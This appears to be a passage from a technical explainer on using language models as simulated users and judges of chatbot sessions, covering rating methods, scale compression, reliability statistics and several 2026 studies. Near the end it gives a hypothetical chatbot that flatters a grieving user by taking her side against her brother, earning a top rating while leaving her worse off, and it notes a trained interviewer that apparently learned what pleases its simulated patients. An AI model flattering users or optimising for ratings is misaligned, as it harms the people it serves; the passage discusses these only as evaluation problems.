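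To summarise such differences, the study averages six scores from 0 to 100 into what it calls the User-Sim Index. Four scores cover behaviour: communication style, how much information the user gives at a time, how the user asks for clarification, and reactions to errors. For each feature, such as the share of short messages, the researchers compare the model's value $M$ with people's value $H$:

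$$100 \times \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H}$$

GPT-4o's 1%, compared with 29% for people, gives a score of about 7 out of 100. The fifth part of the index compares how often the agent succeeds with each kind of user at several levels of difficulty, and the sixth compares the survey ratings.

Ratings make up only a sixth of the index, so a high index doesn't show that a model rates sessions as people do. Of the 31 models, Claude 3 Haiku, from 2024, agreed best with people's ratings (78.3) but had one of the lower indexes (61.8). DeepSeek-V3.1, from 2025, had the highest index, at 76.0. Comparing the human groups with one another gave an index of 92.7.

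The human groups' score of 97.4 for agreement on ratings probably compares group averages, while the models' scores compare ratings task by task. If the human score compared individual answers, two strangers who had different conversations would differ by only 2.6% of the scale on average, which is hard to believe when one step on a three-option question is 50% of the scale. If the score does compare averages, the study exaggerates the gap between models and people on ratings. The effect on the index is small, because even a human score of 75 on this part would lower the index only from 92.7 to about 89.

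The agent passed the benchmark's automatic check in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users. People's ratings hardly differed between sessions that passed the check and sessions that failed it, and people considered the task done in 70.6% of the failed sessions. The conversation error in ratings therefore has to be measured directly rather than inferred from success rates, and this study didn't measure it.

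Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, found that simulated users were also friendlier than real users outside customer service. They took 1,000 real conversations in 16 areas, such as health, job applications and travel, and had simulated users attempt the same tasks with GPT-4o mini as the chatbot. The simulated users gave more positive feedback and revealed more about themselves than the real users did, and they often expressed joy.

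The researchers sorted user messages by the feedback they contained, such as praise, complaints or requests to try again. When GPT-4o mini simulated the user, about 45% of its messages would have had to change category to match the mix among real users. The share was 25–28% for GPT-5.2 and Gemma 3, and 7% for UserLM-8B, a small model trained on real users' messages.

UserLM-8B's good result may not carry over to other tasks. Its training data came from one of the two collections that supplied the real conversations in this test. In the customer-service study, its index was only 62.0, and it sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer service agent.

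### Can a better description fix this?

Zhou and colleagues tried to make simulated users less polite by changing the prompt for GPT-5-mini, which they tested on 50 tasks. The new prompt asked it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors.

| Share of messages with each feature | People | Usual prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
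| Politeness marker | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Emotion or frustration | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Change of strategy | 12% | 8% | 6% |

Politeness improved, but uncertainty rose from about the human rate to twice that. Emotional language became rarer, even though the prompt asked for frustration. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the agent's success rate moved further from its success rate with people. The researchers describe this as a small first experiment that doesn't rule out that a better prompt could work. The frustration figures also come from matching words against a list, which would miss a customer who just writes "No".

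More detail about who the user is can also make a simulated user less realistic. When Liu and colleagues replaced "a human user" with a persona written for the task, such as an adult newly diagnosed with diabetes, GPT-5.2 went from writing 659 words per conversation to 2,102, while real users wrote 150. The simulated users apparently treated the persona as something to talk about. Ruth's persona could have the same effect. A simulated passenger might explain the funeral at length when a real one would have typed a booking number.

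A single simulated user also can't match every group of real users. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria complete retail tasks with GPT-4o as the agent. They chose 18 tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty, from those the agent never completed with a simulated user (also GPT-4o) to those it always completed. This selection set the agent's average success rate with simulated users at 50%.

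The figure was 50.6% for speakers of Standard American English, almost a perfect match, but 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. If the airline had checked its simulated passengers only against the first group, it would have concluded they were accurate.

Errors in opposite directions also cancel out in the overall match. Among US participants, the agent succeeded in 30.8% of the tasks it had never completed with simulated users, but in only 39.0% of those it had completed 60% of the time with them. Some of the gap on the never-completed tasks comes from how the researchers chose them. An agent with a true success rate of 20% fails five times in a row about a third of the time, so some "impossible" tasks were probably just hard. The study measured task success, not how people felt, but it shows that the conversation error can differ between groups of users, and the same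 may be true of their ratings.

### Newer models object more, but to different things

Many of the models in these studies date from 2024 and 2025, so the complaint that simulated users are too agreeable may be going out of date. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, November 2026) tested five newer models. Simulated users wrote the next message in real ChatGPT conversations where the assistant had just challenged or endorsed something the user believed. A judge model then checked whether the simulated user doubted, disputed or rejected what the assistant had said.

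| User | Pushes back after a challenge | Pushes back after an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% |

*Among users who replied. The Claude results come from about 200 conversations and the others from about 1,800.*

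Four of the five models pushed back more than real users did. The test used general conversations, at moments of clear agreement or disagreement, so the same models might still be too polite when playing airline customers. But a developer can no longer assume that the conversation error makes ratings too high. If Claude Sonnet 5.5 plays the user, a judge model might find more signs of dissatisfaction than it would find with real users.

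GPT-6 Luna, the model that Huang studied most closely, objected equally often whether or not the assistant had agreed with the user. Whether the assistant was right mattered more. When the assistant endorsed a claim, Luna objected 16% of the time if a judge model considered the claim correct and 58% of the time if the judge considered it wrong. Real users objected 7% and 12% of the time, respectively.

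In one conversation, the user made a mistaken argument about black holes and the assistant agreed with it. The real user repeated the argument, but Luna, playing the same user, explained why it was wrong.

This could distort ratings for reasons that have little to do with politeness. Suppose the airline's chatbot gives Ruth the wrong baggage allowance in a friendly and confident tone. Most real passengers wouldn't notice until they reached the airport, and would rate the chat highly. A simulated passenger who knows the rules might object, and the judge model would then lower the rating. The airline should care about the error, and the low rating could help find it, but that rating would poorly predict what passengers would say in a survey that day.

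Huang also tried two remedies on Luna. Showing it examples of real users' replies brought its overall amount of pushback closer to the real level but didn't teach it when to push back. Telling it to use only knowledge the user had shown reduced how often it objected to wrongly endorsed claims from 57% to 41%, still several times the rate for real users.

Judge models produced all of these labels, and the split by correctness was not planned in advance. When the main comparison was repeated with two other judge models, one set of labels again showed Luna to be less sensitive than real users to being challenged, and the other showed almost no difference. The high overall level of pushback is a separate finding. Real users also left more often after a challenge, while simulated users rarely chose to stop.

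### The best results so far

Dou and colleagues tested both errors together, and their results are the most favourable to simulated ratings. GPT-4o played the users from the 909 real conversations, working on the same maths problems and documents with the same nine assistants. A later version of GPT-4o rated the simulated sessions, and the researchers compared its ratings with the real users' ratings.

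With a plain prompt, the simulated maths students wrote about 90 words per message, while real ones wrote 16. The researchers then added a profile of each user. The best profile for maths described how the user interacted, including how long their messages were, how they asked for clarification and how they responded to feedback. For documents, the best profile also covered the user's writing style and preferences for the text.

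| What the ratings are compared for | Maths, plain prompt | Maths, profile | Documents, plain prompt | Documents, profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single conversations | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| 27 groups of conversations | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Nine assistants | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

*Rank correlations between simulated and real ratings.*

The paper's headline figures are correlations for the 27 groups, each containing one assistant's conversations at one level of difficulty or for one type of document. Averaging within a group removes much of the noise, and the profiles clearly helped. For single conversations the correlations are much lower, and for documents the profile made almost no difference.

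Low agreement on single conversations is partly due to variation among real users. In 34 cases, two real users worked on the same maths problem with the same assistant, and in 56% of these pairs their ratings differed by more than one point.

The last row of the table is the relevant one for a developer choosing between assistants. In maths the plain prompt did slightly better than the profile, but with only nine assistants the difference means little. Neither prompt ranked the document assistants well, though there was little difference between them, since real users gave seven of the nine an average between 8.4 and 8.9.

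These correlations don't show whether the simulated ratings are too high, but the paper's other results allow a rough estimate. The paper also used its best simulated users to benchmark 18 assistants. Real users had rated the same versions of seven of these assistants, on nearly the same mix of problems and documents. For those seven, simulated ratings averaged 0.4 points higher than real ones in maths and 0.25 points higher in documents, on a ten-point scale. This total error is small compared with GPT-5.1's reading error in customer service.

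The errors for particular assistants are larger than the average shows, though. Real maths students gave Llama 3.1 70B an average of 8.2 and GPT-4o mini 7.6, while simulated students gave them 7.7 and 8.6. A developer who relied on the simulation would have picked the assistant that real students rated lower, although with about 50 real conversations per assistant, some of this could be chance.

The study also suggests where the remaining disagreement comes from. When GPT-4o rated the real conversations, its correlation with users' ratings across the 27 groups was 0.83 for maths and 0.89 for documents. Replacing the real conversations with the best simulated ones lowered these to 0.77 and 0.70. Differences between correlations don't add up exactly, but for documents the simulated conversations seem to cause more of the disagreement than GPT-4o's ratings do. Making the messages more lifelike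 may not solve this, because Dou and colleagues found that the simulated users who wrote most like real ones didn't always give the most accurate ratings.

The study's main weakness is that GPT-4o extracted each profile from the same conversation that the simulated user was supposed to reproduce. The researchers' initial list of traits included how the user expresses emotions such as frustration or enthusiasm. If a student was frustrated because the assistant was bad, the profile could include that frustration, and the simulated student could then reproduce it. Some of the improvement may therefore come from information about how the session went.

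An airline with a new chatbot has no passenger conversations with it from which to build profiles. It could take the profiles from passengers' chats with the old chatbot, which is close to what Dou and colleagues did when they benchmarked the 18 assistants. A fair test would have the same real users talk to both chatbots, take the profiles only from the old chatbot's conversations, and compare the simulated ratings of the new chatbot with the users' own.

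### When the error favours one chatbot

Scores can be too high for every chatbot and still favour one of them, as Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues show in *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (October 2026). They trained Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to conduct a first psychiatric interview by having it practise on simulated patients, then compared it with the untrained version using 60 cases. Psychiatrists played the patients in one part of the study, and Gemini 3 Flash played them in another.

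The study doesn't show whether simulated patients rate an interview as human actors do. The psychiatrists who played patients filled in questionnaires afterwards, but the main results include no such ratings from the simulated patients. They do include scores from a judge model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rated the clinical quality of both kinds of interview on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the same judge rated both, the difference between its scores is a conversation error, meaning that it comes from the interviews rather than the rating.

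With simulated patients instead of human actors, the trained version scored 0.23 higher and the untrained version 0.10 higher, so the trained version's lead grew from 0.21 to 0.34. The trained version had most likely learned what works on this particular simulated patient. Its interviews had a median of 60 turns with psychiatrists and 16 with simulated patients. The software also differed between the two settings, and Schmidgall and colleagues did not separate its effect from that of the patients.

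The reading error may have favoured the trained version as well. Other psychiatrists graded the transcripts of the interviews with human actors without knowing which version they were reading. To put their grades and the judge model's on a common scale, the study divides the average improvement by how much it varied from case to case. The result was 0.71 for the psychiatrists, 1.48 for the judge model on the same transcripts, and 2.11 for the judge model on simulated interviews. Some of the increase could be because the judge model's scores were steadier.

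All three comparisons favoured the trained version, so the simulation was right about which version was better. It was much worse at showing which cases the training had helped. Across the 60 cases, the improvement with simulated patients correlated at only 0.09 with the improvement that the psychiatrists saw.

The actors' ratings show that an improvement can look much smaller to the patient than to a judge model. The actors rated the trained version higher for empathy (3.4 against 2.9 out of 5). But its lead on a general questionnaire about the consultation was only 3.0 to 2.8, which could be chance, and it had no lead on a questionnaire about the working relationship, which many actors thought didn't apply to a single interview. On the full set of 127 simulated cases, the judge model's score for alliance and communication rose from 0.32 to 0.83. The questions differ, so these numbers aren't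 directly comparable, but a developer who saw only the simulated result would probably have expected patients to notice a much bigger change.

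## What goes wrong when a language model answers on a Likert scale?

Language models that fill in questionnaires tend to use less of the scale than people do, and their answers to different items are too consistent with each other. The usual statistic for a questionnaire's reliability detects neither problem, and some ways of getting a rating from the model make it use even less of the scale.

### From probabilities to a rating

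When a language model is about to answer, it gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability. The evaluator has to turn those probabilities into a rating. Suppose the judge model has read two of the airline's sessions and is about to rate "I felt understood" for each:

| Probability of each rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First session | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 4.15 |
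| Second session | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 3.05 |

The simplest method takes the most likely digit, which is 4 for both sessions, although the model was much less sure that the second customer felt understood. A second method samples a digit at random according to the probabilities, so the second session might get a 4 on one run and a 2 on the next. A third method averages the digits, weighted by their probabilities $p(i)$:

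$$r = \sum_{i=1}^{5} i\,p(i)$$

*TrustJudge* (2025) recommends the weighted average because two different sets of probabilities can have the same most likely digit, as the table shows.

*Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) compared the three methods on 32,000 answers. Eight open models, ranging from 1 to 27 billion parameters, each held 100 conversations with a simulated user. After every reply, the researchers asked the model to rate one of its own states, such as happiness, from 0 to 9. They compared this rating with a probe's estimate of the same state from the model's internal activity. The happiness probe, for instance, measures how far that activity lies along a direction that separates cheerful answers from sad ones.

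| State | Most likely digit | Sampled digit | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Interest | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| Focus | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Impulsivity | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

*Rank correlations between the rating and the probe at the moment of answering.*

The weighted average did best for all four states, though only slightly for impulsivity. Answers based on the most likely digit also covered very little of the scale. Entropy measures this spread, and is 0 when all answers are identical and 3.32 when all ten digits are equally common. It was between 0.53 and 1.06 for the most likely digit. For the weighted average it was between 0.85 and 1.54, about the same as for sampled digits.

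Research on judge models supports this. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that the probability-weighted average of the digits consistently beat the most likely digit. When the model reasoned before answering, the probability was often concentrated on one digit, so the average was almost the same as the most likely digit. Leaving out the reasoning often improved the results. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) also found that scores based on the probabilities usually did better than single digits. An evaluator who can't see a model's probabilities can approximate the average by asking the same question many times and averaging the answers.

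The weighted average will rarely identify a furious customer, because it reaches 1 or 5 only if the model is certain. To estimate how many customers were unhappy, the airline could instead add up the probabilities of 1 and 2, which come to 5% for the first session and 35% for the second.

### Letting the model answer in words

In a fourth method, the model answers in words instead of digits. In *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025), the model plays a consumer and writes a short statement about whether it would buy a product. A second program turns the statement into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with the vectors of five reference statements, one for each point on the scale. The closer the match, the higher the probability the program assigns to that point. The paper also tests a simpler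 variant in which a fresh copy of the model reads the statement and picks the number.

Statements about the same subject have similar vectors even when they express opposite opinions. According to *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026), the similarities typically differ by only 0.05 to 0.10. Suppose Ruth's simulated answer, "I suppose so, but I had to repeat myself", has similarities of 0.80, 0.82, 0.84, 0.86 and 0.83 to the five reference statements. If the probabilities are proportional to these numbers, they are almost equal and the average rating is 3.02. If the evaluator first subtracts the lowest similarity from all five, the average is 3.67. Some such adjustment is necessary, but the evaluator's formula then partly determines how widely the ratings spread, so a wide spread is weak evidence that the simulated users differ as much as real ones do.

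The range of the scale matters too. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100 scales and found that models agreed with people most on 0–5. But Liu, James and colleagues found that the best range changed with the judge model and the dataset, so 0–5 is only a sensible default.

### Whose happiness does the rating describe?

Martorell and Bianchi also asked the models how happy, interested, focused and impulsive the user seemed. Each model had just been the assistant in the conversation, so it was rating the simulated user from the outside.

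The models' ratings of the user were associated with their ratings of themselves. On a standardised scale where 0 means no association and 1 means that two ratings move in step, the association was 0.27 for happiness and 0.38 for focus. The researchers also asked how the assistant seemed, which should be nearly the same question as asking the model about itself. The association between those ratings and the self-ratings was not much stronger for happiness (0.39) and was weaker for focus (0.31).

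Some overlap between the two speakers' ratings is reasonable, because a pleasant conversation tends to be pleasant on both sides. But it could also mean that the models rate the general mood of the text, regardless of which speaker the question names. If so, a cheerful chatbot would raise the rating of a customer who wasn't cheerful. Larger models distinguished the two speakers better, and developers mostly use models far larger than the ones tested, so the problem may be smaller in practice.

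The study also found that asking a question changes the model's internal state. A rating question about the user moved the probe's reading by a median of 2.8 standard deviations, and even a question about the length of the last reply moved it by 3.1. Martorell and Bianchi therefore asked each question in a separate copy of the conversation to keep it out of the record. Evaluators should do the same, because asking the model playing Ruth for a rating halfway through and leaving the exchange in the transcript may change her later messages.

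### How much of the scale do models use?

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, had 37 models answer a questionnaire on behalf of real people. The questionnaire had 68 items about attitudes to change, engagement at work and job performance, and 263 employees in Lithuania had completed it in spring 2020. For 100 of these employees, each model received a profile of 11 facts, such as age, role and years in the job, but no conversation transcript, and answered all the items in character.

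The models' answers varied too little. The standard deviation of a respondent's answers across the items averaged 1.19 points for employees and 0.79 for models playing employees. The models' share of answers at either end of the scale was 22 percentage points lower than people's, and their share at the midpoint was 17 points higher.

These figures describe how much one respondent's answers vary from item to item. Variation between respondents on the same item matters more for comparing chatbots, and it was compressed more strongly. For the median model, the standard deviation was 0.55 times the human value on the performance items and 0.47 times on the engagement items.

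The researchers had prompted the models to use the whole scale and not to make themselves look good. They also tried examples of real people's answers and an explicit instruction against bias, but neither closed the gap.

*Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (Song and Hong, 2026) found that answers at the bottom of the scale can disappear almost completely. The study used a Korean survey in which 6,245 adults rated how well they could do 14 tasks on a computer or mobile device, from 1 (not at all) to 4 (very much). An open model from OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b, answered the same items for 1,300 personas whose age, education, region and sex matched the population.

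| | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers of 1, computer items | 21.5% | 0.2% |
| Answers of 1, mobile items | 13.7% | 0.3% |
| Respondents who answered 1 to every computer item | 14.2% | 0% |
| Respondents who answered 1 to every mobile item | 6.5% | 0% |

Among people aged 60 or over with at most a primary education, 86.3% answered 1 to every computer item, but none of the personas in that group did.

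The researchers compared the language model's answers with a Rasch model, which predicts the probability of each answer from a person's skill and an item's difficulty. On 12 of the 14 items, the answers were more predictable than the Rasch model implies. Sampling the most likely digit or copying earlier answers can't explain this, because the researchers sampled each digit at full randomness and asked every item in a separate request. The language model also reasoned briefly before each answer, which may have narrowed its choices, as research on judge models suggests.

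A survey designer who relied on these answers would have merged the two lowest options, since almost none of the answers used the bottom one. Song and Hong calculated that doing this to the real data would raise the share of people at the very bottom of the computer scale from about 14% to 26%. A chatbot developer could make a similar mistake by concluding that no customers are very unhappy.

### Why the reliability statistic doesn't notice

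Researchers often judge a questionnaire with several items by Cronbach's alpha, which measures internal consistency, or how far the items vary together. For $k$ items, it is

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_T^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of item $i$ across respondents and $\sigma_T^2$ is the variance of their total scores. Values above about 0.8 usually count as good.

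Take four items about a chatbot, each with a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with each of the others. The variance of the total is the sum of the four variances and twelve covariances (six pairs, each counted twice), which is $4 + 12 \times 0.5 = 10$. So

$$\alpha = \frac{4}{3}\left(1 - \frac{4}{10}\right) = 0.8$$

Now suppose a model answers for the same customers and every variance and covariance shrinks to 0.45 times its old value. The item variances add up to 1.8 and the variance of the total is 4.5:

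$$\alpha = \frac{4}{3}\left(1 - \frac{1.8}{4.5}\right) = 0.8$$

The standard deviations have fallen by a third, but alpha is unchanged because it depends only on the ratio of the two variances.

Nearly the same thing happened in the Korean survey. On the computer items, the sum of the model's item variances was 0.45 times the human value, and the variance of its total score was 0.41 times the human value. Alpha was 0.944 for the model and 0.965 for people. On the mobile items, both variances were about half the human value, and alpha was 0.937 for the model and 0.938 for people. Song and Hong conclude that high internal consistency is not enough to justify replacing real pilot data.

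Alpha can improve when the answers get less realistic. In the Lithuanian study, it was higher for the models than for people in 79% of comparisons. The models also answered consistently when the researchers gave them the same profiles 20 times. Their median reliability was 0.87 out of 1, compared with a published figure of 0.78 for people who take the questionnaire twice. A developer who checked only these two statistics might conclude that the simulated respondents were better than real ones.

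### Small differences can look large

A narrow spread also distorts comparisons between chatbots. Researchers often divide the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, so that they can compare results from different scales. The result is an effect size. Suppose the airline's new chatbot scores 0.4 points higher than the old one:

$$\frac{0.4}{1.00} = 0.40 \qquad\qquad \frac{0.4}{0.55} \approx 0.73$$

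If real customers' ratings have a standard deviation of 1, a 0.4-point difference is an effect size of 0.40, which most researchers would call fairly small. If the simulated ratings have a standard deviation of 0.55, the same difference is an effect size of 0.73, which many would call fairly large.

This also affects how many sessions the airline thinks it needs. A common rule of thumb is that a test has about an 80% chance of detecting an effect $d$ if each group has $16/d^2$ sessions. That gives 100 sessions per chatbot for an effect of 0.40 and 30 for an effect of 0.73. If the airline used the simulated result to plan a trial with real customers, it would recruit less than a third of the people it needed.

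If a judge model compresses all differences equally, the difference between the chatbots also shrinks, from 0.4 to 0.22 points, and the effect size stays at 0.40. The effect size is inflated when the model's ratings reflect the difference between the chatbots but leave out much of the difference between customers. That seems likely in practice, because the chatbots' replies are in the transcript and much of what makes customers differ isn't. The airline should therefore report the difference in points and, if it has real ratings, take the standard deviation from those.

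### Plausible answers, wrong relationships

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė gave each model a score from 0 to 1 for how closely its answers resembled the employees'. The score combines five comparisons: how often each answer occurs, how the items correlate, how reliable the answers are, one indirect effect, and the differences between groups such as managers and other staff.

| Source of the 100 sets of answers | Similarity to the full human sample |
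|---|---|
| The same 100 employees' real answers | 0.89 |
| Statistical baseline without a language model | 0.82 |
| Best language model (MiniMax-M3) | 0.81 |
| Worst language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 0.59 |
| Average of all the models' answers | 0.56 |

The baseline is a Gaussian copula. It records how often people chose each answer and how their answers to different items were correlated, then generates random respondents with the same patterns. It doesn't use the meaning of the questions. The researchers fitted it only to the 163 employees the models weren't simulating.

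The baseline was built from 163 completed questionnaires, while the models had only profiles, so the comparison may be unfair. A company needs real answers to build such a baseline, but with 163 of them it could match the best of the 37 models without using a language model.

The best model's total score of 0.81 also overstates how closely it matched real people. MiniMax-M3 scored 0.998 for reproducing the indirect effect, higher than the 100 real employees (0.71), but only 0.71 for reproducing how often people chose each answer, where the employees scored 0.996. If its score for the indirect effect had been 0.71, its total would have been about 0.76. A simple classifier could also tell its respondents from real ones with almost no errors.

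Averaging all the models' answers gave a worse result than any single model. It removed differences between respondents, which were already too small, and kept the errors the models shared. Adding more judge models therefore won't fix range compression.

A more practical test is whether simulated answers can be used to make predictions about real people. The researchers fitted a formula that predicts job performance from attitudes and engagement, then tested it on employees whose data it had not used. Fitted to other employees' data, the formula explained 28% of the variation in performance ($R^2 = 0.28$). Fitted to the models' answers, it had an average $R^2$ of −0.14, meaning it was less accurate than predicting the same average performance for everyone.

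Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, did as well as the human data, but MiniMax-M3 scored −0.24, so a high similarity score didn't identify the useful models. The models' answers averaged about half a point lower than people's, which may explain part of the failure, because a formula with the right slopes will still miss if its predictions are all too low.

The models also exaggerated one relationship in the human data and produced others that the human data don't clearly show. Employees with better attitudes to change tended to be more engaged, and more engaged employees tended to perform better. The indirect effect of attitudes on performance through engagement was 0.16 in the human data and 0.42 for the median model. The researchers then chose seven other indirect paths for which the human data showed no clear effect. When they pooled the models' answers, four of the seven were statistically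 significant.

The pooled result calls for some caution, because thousands of simulated questionnaires can make an effect significant even if it is too small to detect in 263 people. The results for individual models are better evidence, since each model had only about 100 respondents. The median model still produced two significant paths out of seven, when chance alone would rarely produce even one.

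An airline could easily run into this problem if it used simulated customers to test whether fast replies increase satisfaction by making customers feel understood. That explanation sounds right, so the simulated customers may well confirm it, whether or not it's true of real passengers.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė suggest two reasons why the answers are too coherent. A model may reduce a persona to one general quality, such as "hardworking", and apply it to every item. Or it may give a 4 early on and repeat it for similar-sounding statements. They haven't tested either explanation.

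When the researchers changed a persona from non-manager to manager or back, the models' answers did move in the same direction as the real difference between the two groups and by about the same amount, 0.49 standard deviations compared with 0.46. The researchers think simulated answers are good enough for a pilot study that only needs the direction of an effect. That seems reasonable for the main effects, but the seven paths show that relying on simulated answers is risky when nobody knows whether an effect exists.

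### Agreeable answers, desirable answers

Some people tend to agree with statements regardless of their content, which survey researchers call acquiescence. *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (Vogelsmeier, Oliveira and colleagues, 2025) describes language models as notorious for it. The Lithuanian data suggest a milder problem. Two of the questionnaires contain statements both for and against change, so a respondent who agrees with both is probably just agreeable. On average, the models were only 0.24 standard deviations more agreeable than people. But the difference depended heavily on the model, ranging from −0.54 (Claude Sonnet 5) to +1.26 (Amazon's Nova 2 Lite).

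Satisfaction surveys are poorly suited to detecting a judge model's tendency to agree with statements regardless of content, because their items are often all worded so that agreement indicates satisfaction. If a model agrees with "I felt understood", "I would use this chatbot again" and "My problem was solved", the user may have been satisfied, or the model may simply tend to agree. Adding a reversed item, such as "I had to repeat myself", would help to distinguish the two.

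A respondent can also choose answers that make a good impression. Martorell and Bianchi cite a 2024 study by Salecha and colleagues, which found that models give more socially desirable answers when they can infer that someone is assessing them. A customer-satisfaction form is fairly obviously an assessment, but it's less clear which answer is desirable. A polite customer would give a high rating, while a low one might make a judge model appear rigorous.

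### Wording, order and language

Scores can also change for reasons that shouldn't matter. Vogelsmeier and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Bisbee and colleagues in which models answered a US election survey while playing the roles of thousands of its real respondents. The distribution of answers changed with small changes to the prompt, and also over three months when the prompt stayed the same.

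People are also sensitive to wording, but models don't reliably shift in the same way. Tjuatja and colleagues, whose work the same review describes, tested nine models on pairs of questions known to bring out human response biases. The models often shifted in the opposite direction to people, and they also reacted to changes that should have made no difference.

In the Lithuanian study, translating the questionnaire into English changed the average answer to an item by 0.26 points, compared with 0.05 points between two runs in the same language. Splitting the questionnaire into separate requests had a larger effect. The scores of five models moved by about 0.24 to 0.35 standard deviations with one request per questionnaire, and Llama 4 Maverick's moved by 1.26 standard deviations with one request per group of related items.

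The order of the answer options doesn't always matter, though. Song and Hong reversed the four options for 250 personas, and the share of answers at the bottom of the scale was still at most 0.4%.

Such shifts are a particular risk for comparisons over time. When the judge model changes, the airline should rate the old transcripts again instead of comparing new ratings with last quarter's.

### One tendency behind many questionnaires

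In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects such as personality, empathy, anxiety and values. They asked each item separately, without telling the model who to answer as. They then used principal component analysis to find the single dimension that captures the most variation between the models' scores. This first dimension accounted for 47.1% of the variance, and the second for 12.0%.

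If the questionnaires measured separate traits in the models, one dimension shouldn't explain so much. To identify this dimension, the researchers had three psychology students rate 289 of the items without knowing the hypothesis. Models at one end were more willing to endorse statements about inner experience, such as feelings and bodily sensations, while those at the other end gave more socially desirable answers. Together with four other properties of the items, this explained only 22.1% of the variance in how strongly the items were related to the dimension.

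Models from the same company could have very different scores. GPT-5.4-Pro had the lowest score, −10.34, while GPT-5.4 had 1.42, on a scale that ran up to 8.05.

The 47.1% describes differences between models, not the share of any one simulated customer's answers that comes from a general tendency. It also comes from prompts that didn't specify who the respondent was. In a second version, the models answered as a typical human. The items on which their answers then differed much less were largely the ones that had defined the dimension. This suggests that a model that tends not to claim feelings of its own may still describe a human's, which is encouraging for in-character ratings.

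An evaluator could test for any remaining reluctance by giving several judge models the same transcripts with two versions of the item, "I felt understood" and "The customer felt understood". If the models disagree more on the first version, part of the score reflects how readily each model agrees with statements that begin "I felt".

### Does this apply to a model that has read the transcript?

Most of this evidence comes from models that answered from a persona alone. A judge model also has a conversation to go on, which should make its ratings vary more, and for a good reason. Let $Y$ be a customer's real rating and $X$ everything the model has read. Then

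$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \operatorname{Var}\big(E[Y \mid X]\big) + E\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid X)\big]$$

The variance in customers' real ratings is the sum of two terms. The first is how much the best possible guesses vary from one customer to another. The second is how much ratings vary among customers with identical profiles. A model that gives its best guess for every customer reproduces only the first term. If a profile explains a quarter of the variance in real ratings, the best guesses will have half the standard deviation of the real ratings, which is about what Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found.

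With a transcript, a judge model's ratings vary more, but still less than the real ratings. If the model's ratings are perfectly calibrated, their standard deviation divided by that of the real ratings equals the correlation between the two. In the EmoHarbor study, the correlation for mood improvement was 0.61, so even perfectly calibrated ratings would have only 61% of the real spread. A narrow spread therefore doesn't show that a judge model is bad at predicting individual customers, but it does make the spread unsuitable for calculating effect sizes or estimating how many customers were very unhappy.

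Sampling a digit from the model's probabilities would restore the missing spread if those probabilities matched how real people answer. They evidently didn't in the Korean survey, though giving the model a transcript might improve them.

The direction of the bias also differs between tasks. The models gave lower answers than people when playing Lithuanian employees, whereas GPT-5.1 gave higher ratings than people when judging customer-service conversations. A correction derived from persona-only surveys could therefore make a judge model's ratings less accurate.

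The weakness of alpha does carry over, because it follows from the formula, not from what the model has read. For example, the therapy simulation's 36-item alliance questionnaire could have an excellent alpha even if the model formed one general impression of the session and repeated it 36 times. There is some evidence that models do this after reading a conversation. In the study by Martorell and Bianchi, ratings of happiness and focus correlated at 0.42, although the probe readings for the two states were almost unrelated just before the question. The researchers asked about each state separately, so the model couldn't have copied its earlier answer.

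The missing low end may carry over as well, since it persisted when the model had clear evidence for a low answer. In one version of the Korean study, the prompt stated that 25 of the personas had not used the internet in the past month. For these personas, the model answered 1 ("not at all") to 17% of the computer items and 2 to 75% of them. People who had reported the same thing answered 1 to 78% of the items. The model's answers were low, but usually one point above the minimum. A judge model with the same tendency would give a 2 to many customers who would have given a 1, so an airline that counted the 1s to see how many people its chatbot had badly let down would miss most of them.

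## Does a high rating mean the session was good for the person?

A person can rate a session highly and be no better off, so even a judge model that reproduced every user's rating exactly would not show whether the chatbot had helped them.

Suppose Ruth were a real person. After the funeral, she tells a chatbot that she and her brother quarreled over who should pay for it. The chatbot says that she is right and he is selfish. She writes "Thank you, I feel so much better" and rates the chat 5 out of 5. She then doesn't speak to her brother for a year, and she misses him.

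| What an evaluator could measure | In Ruth's case | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling expressed in the text | "I feel so much better" | The transcript |
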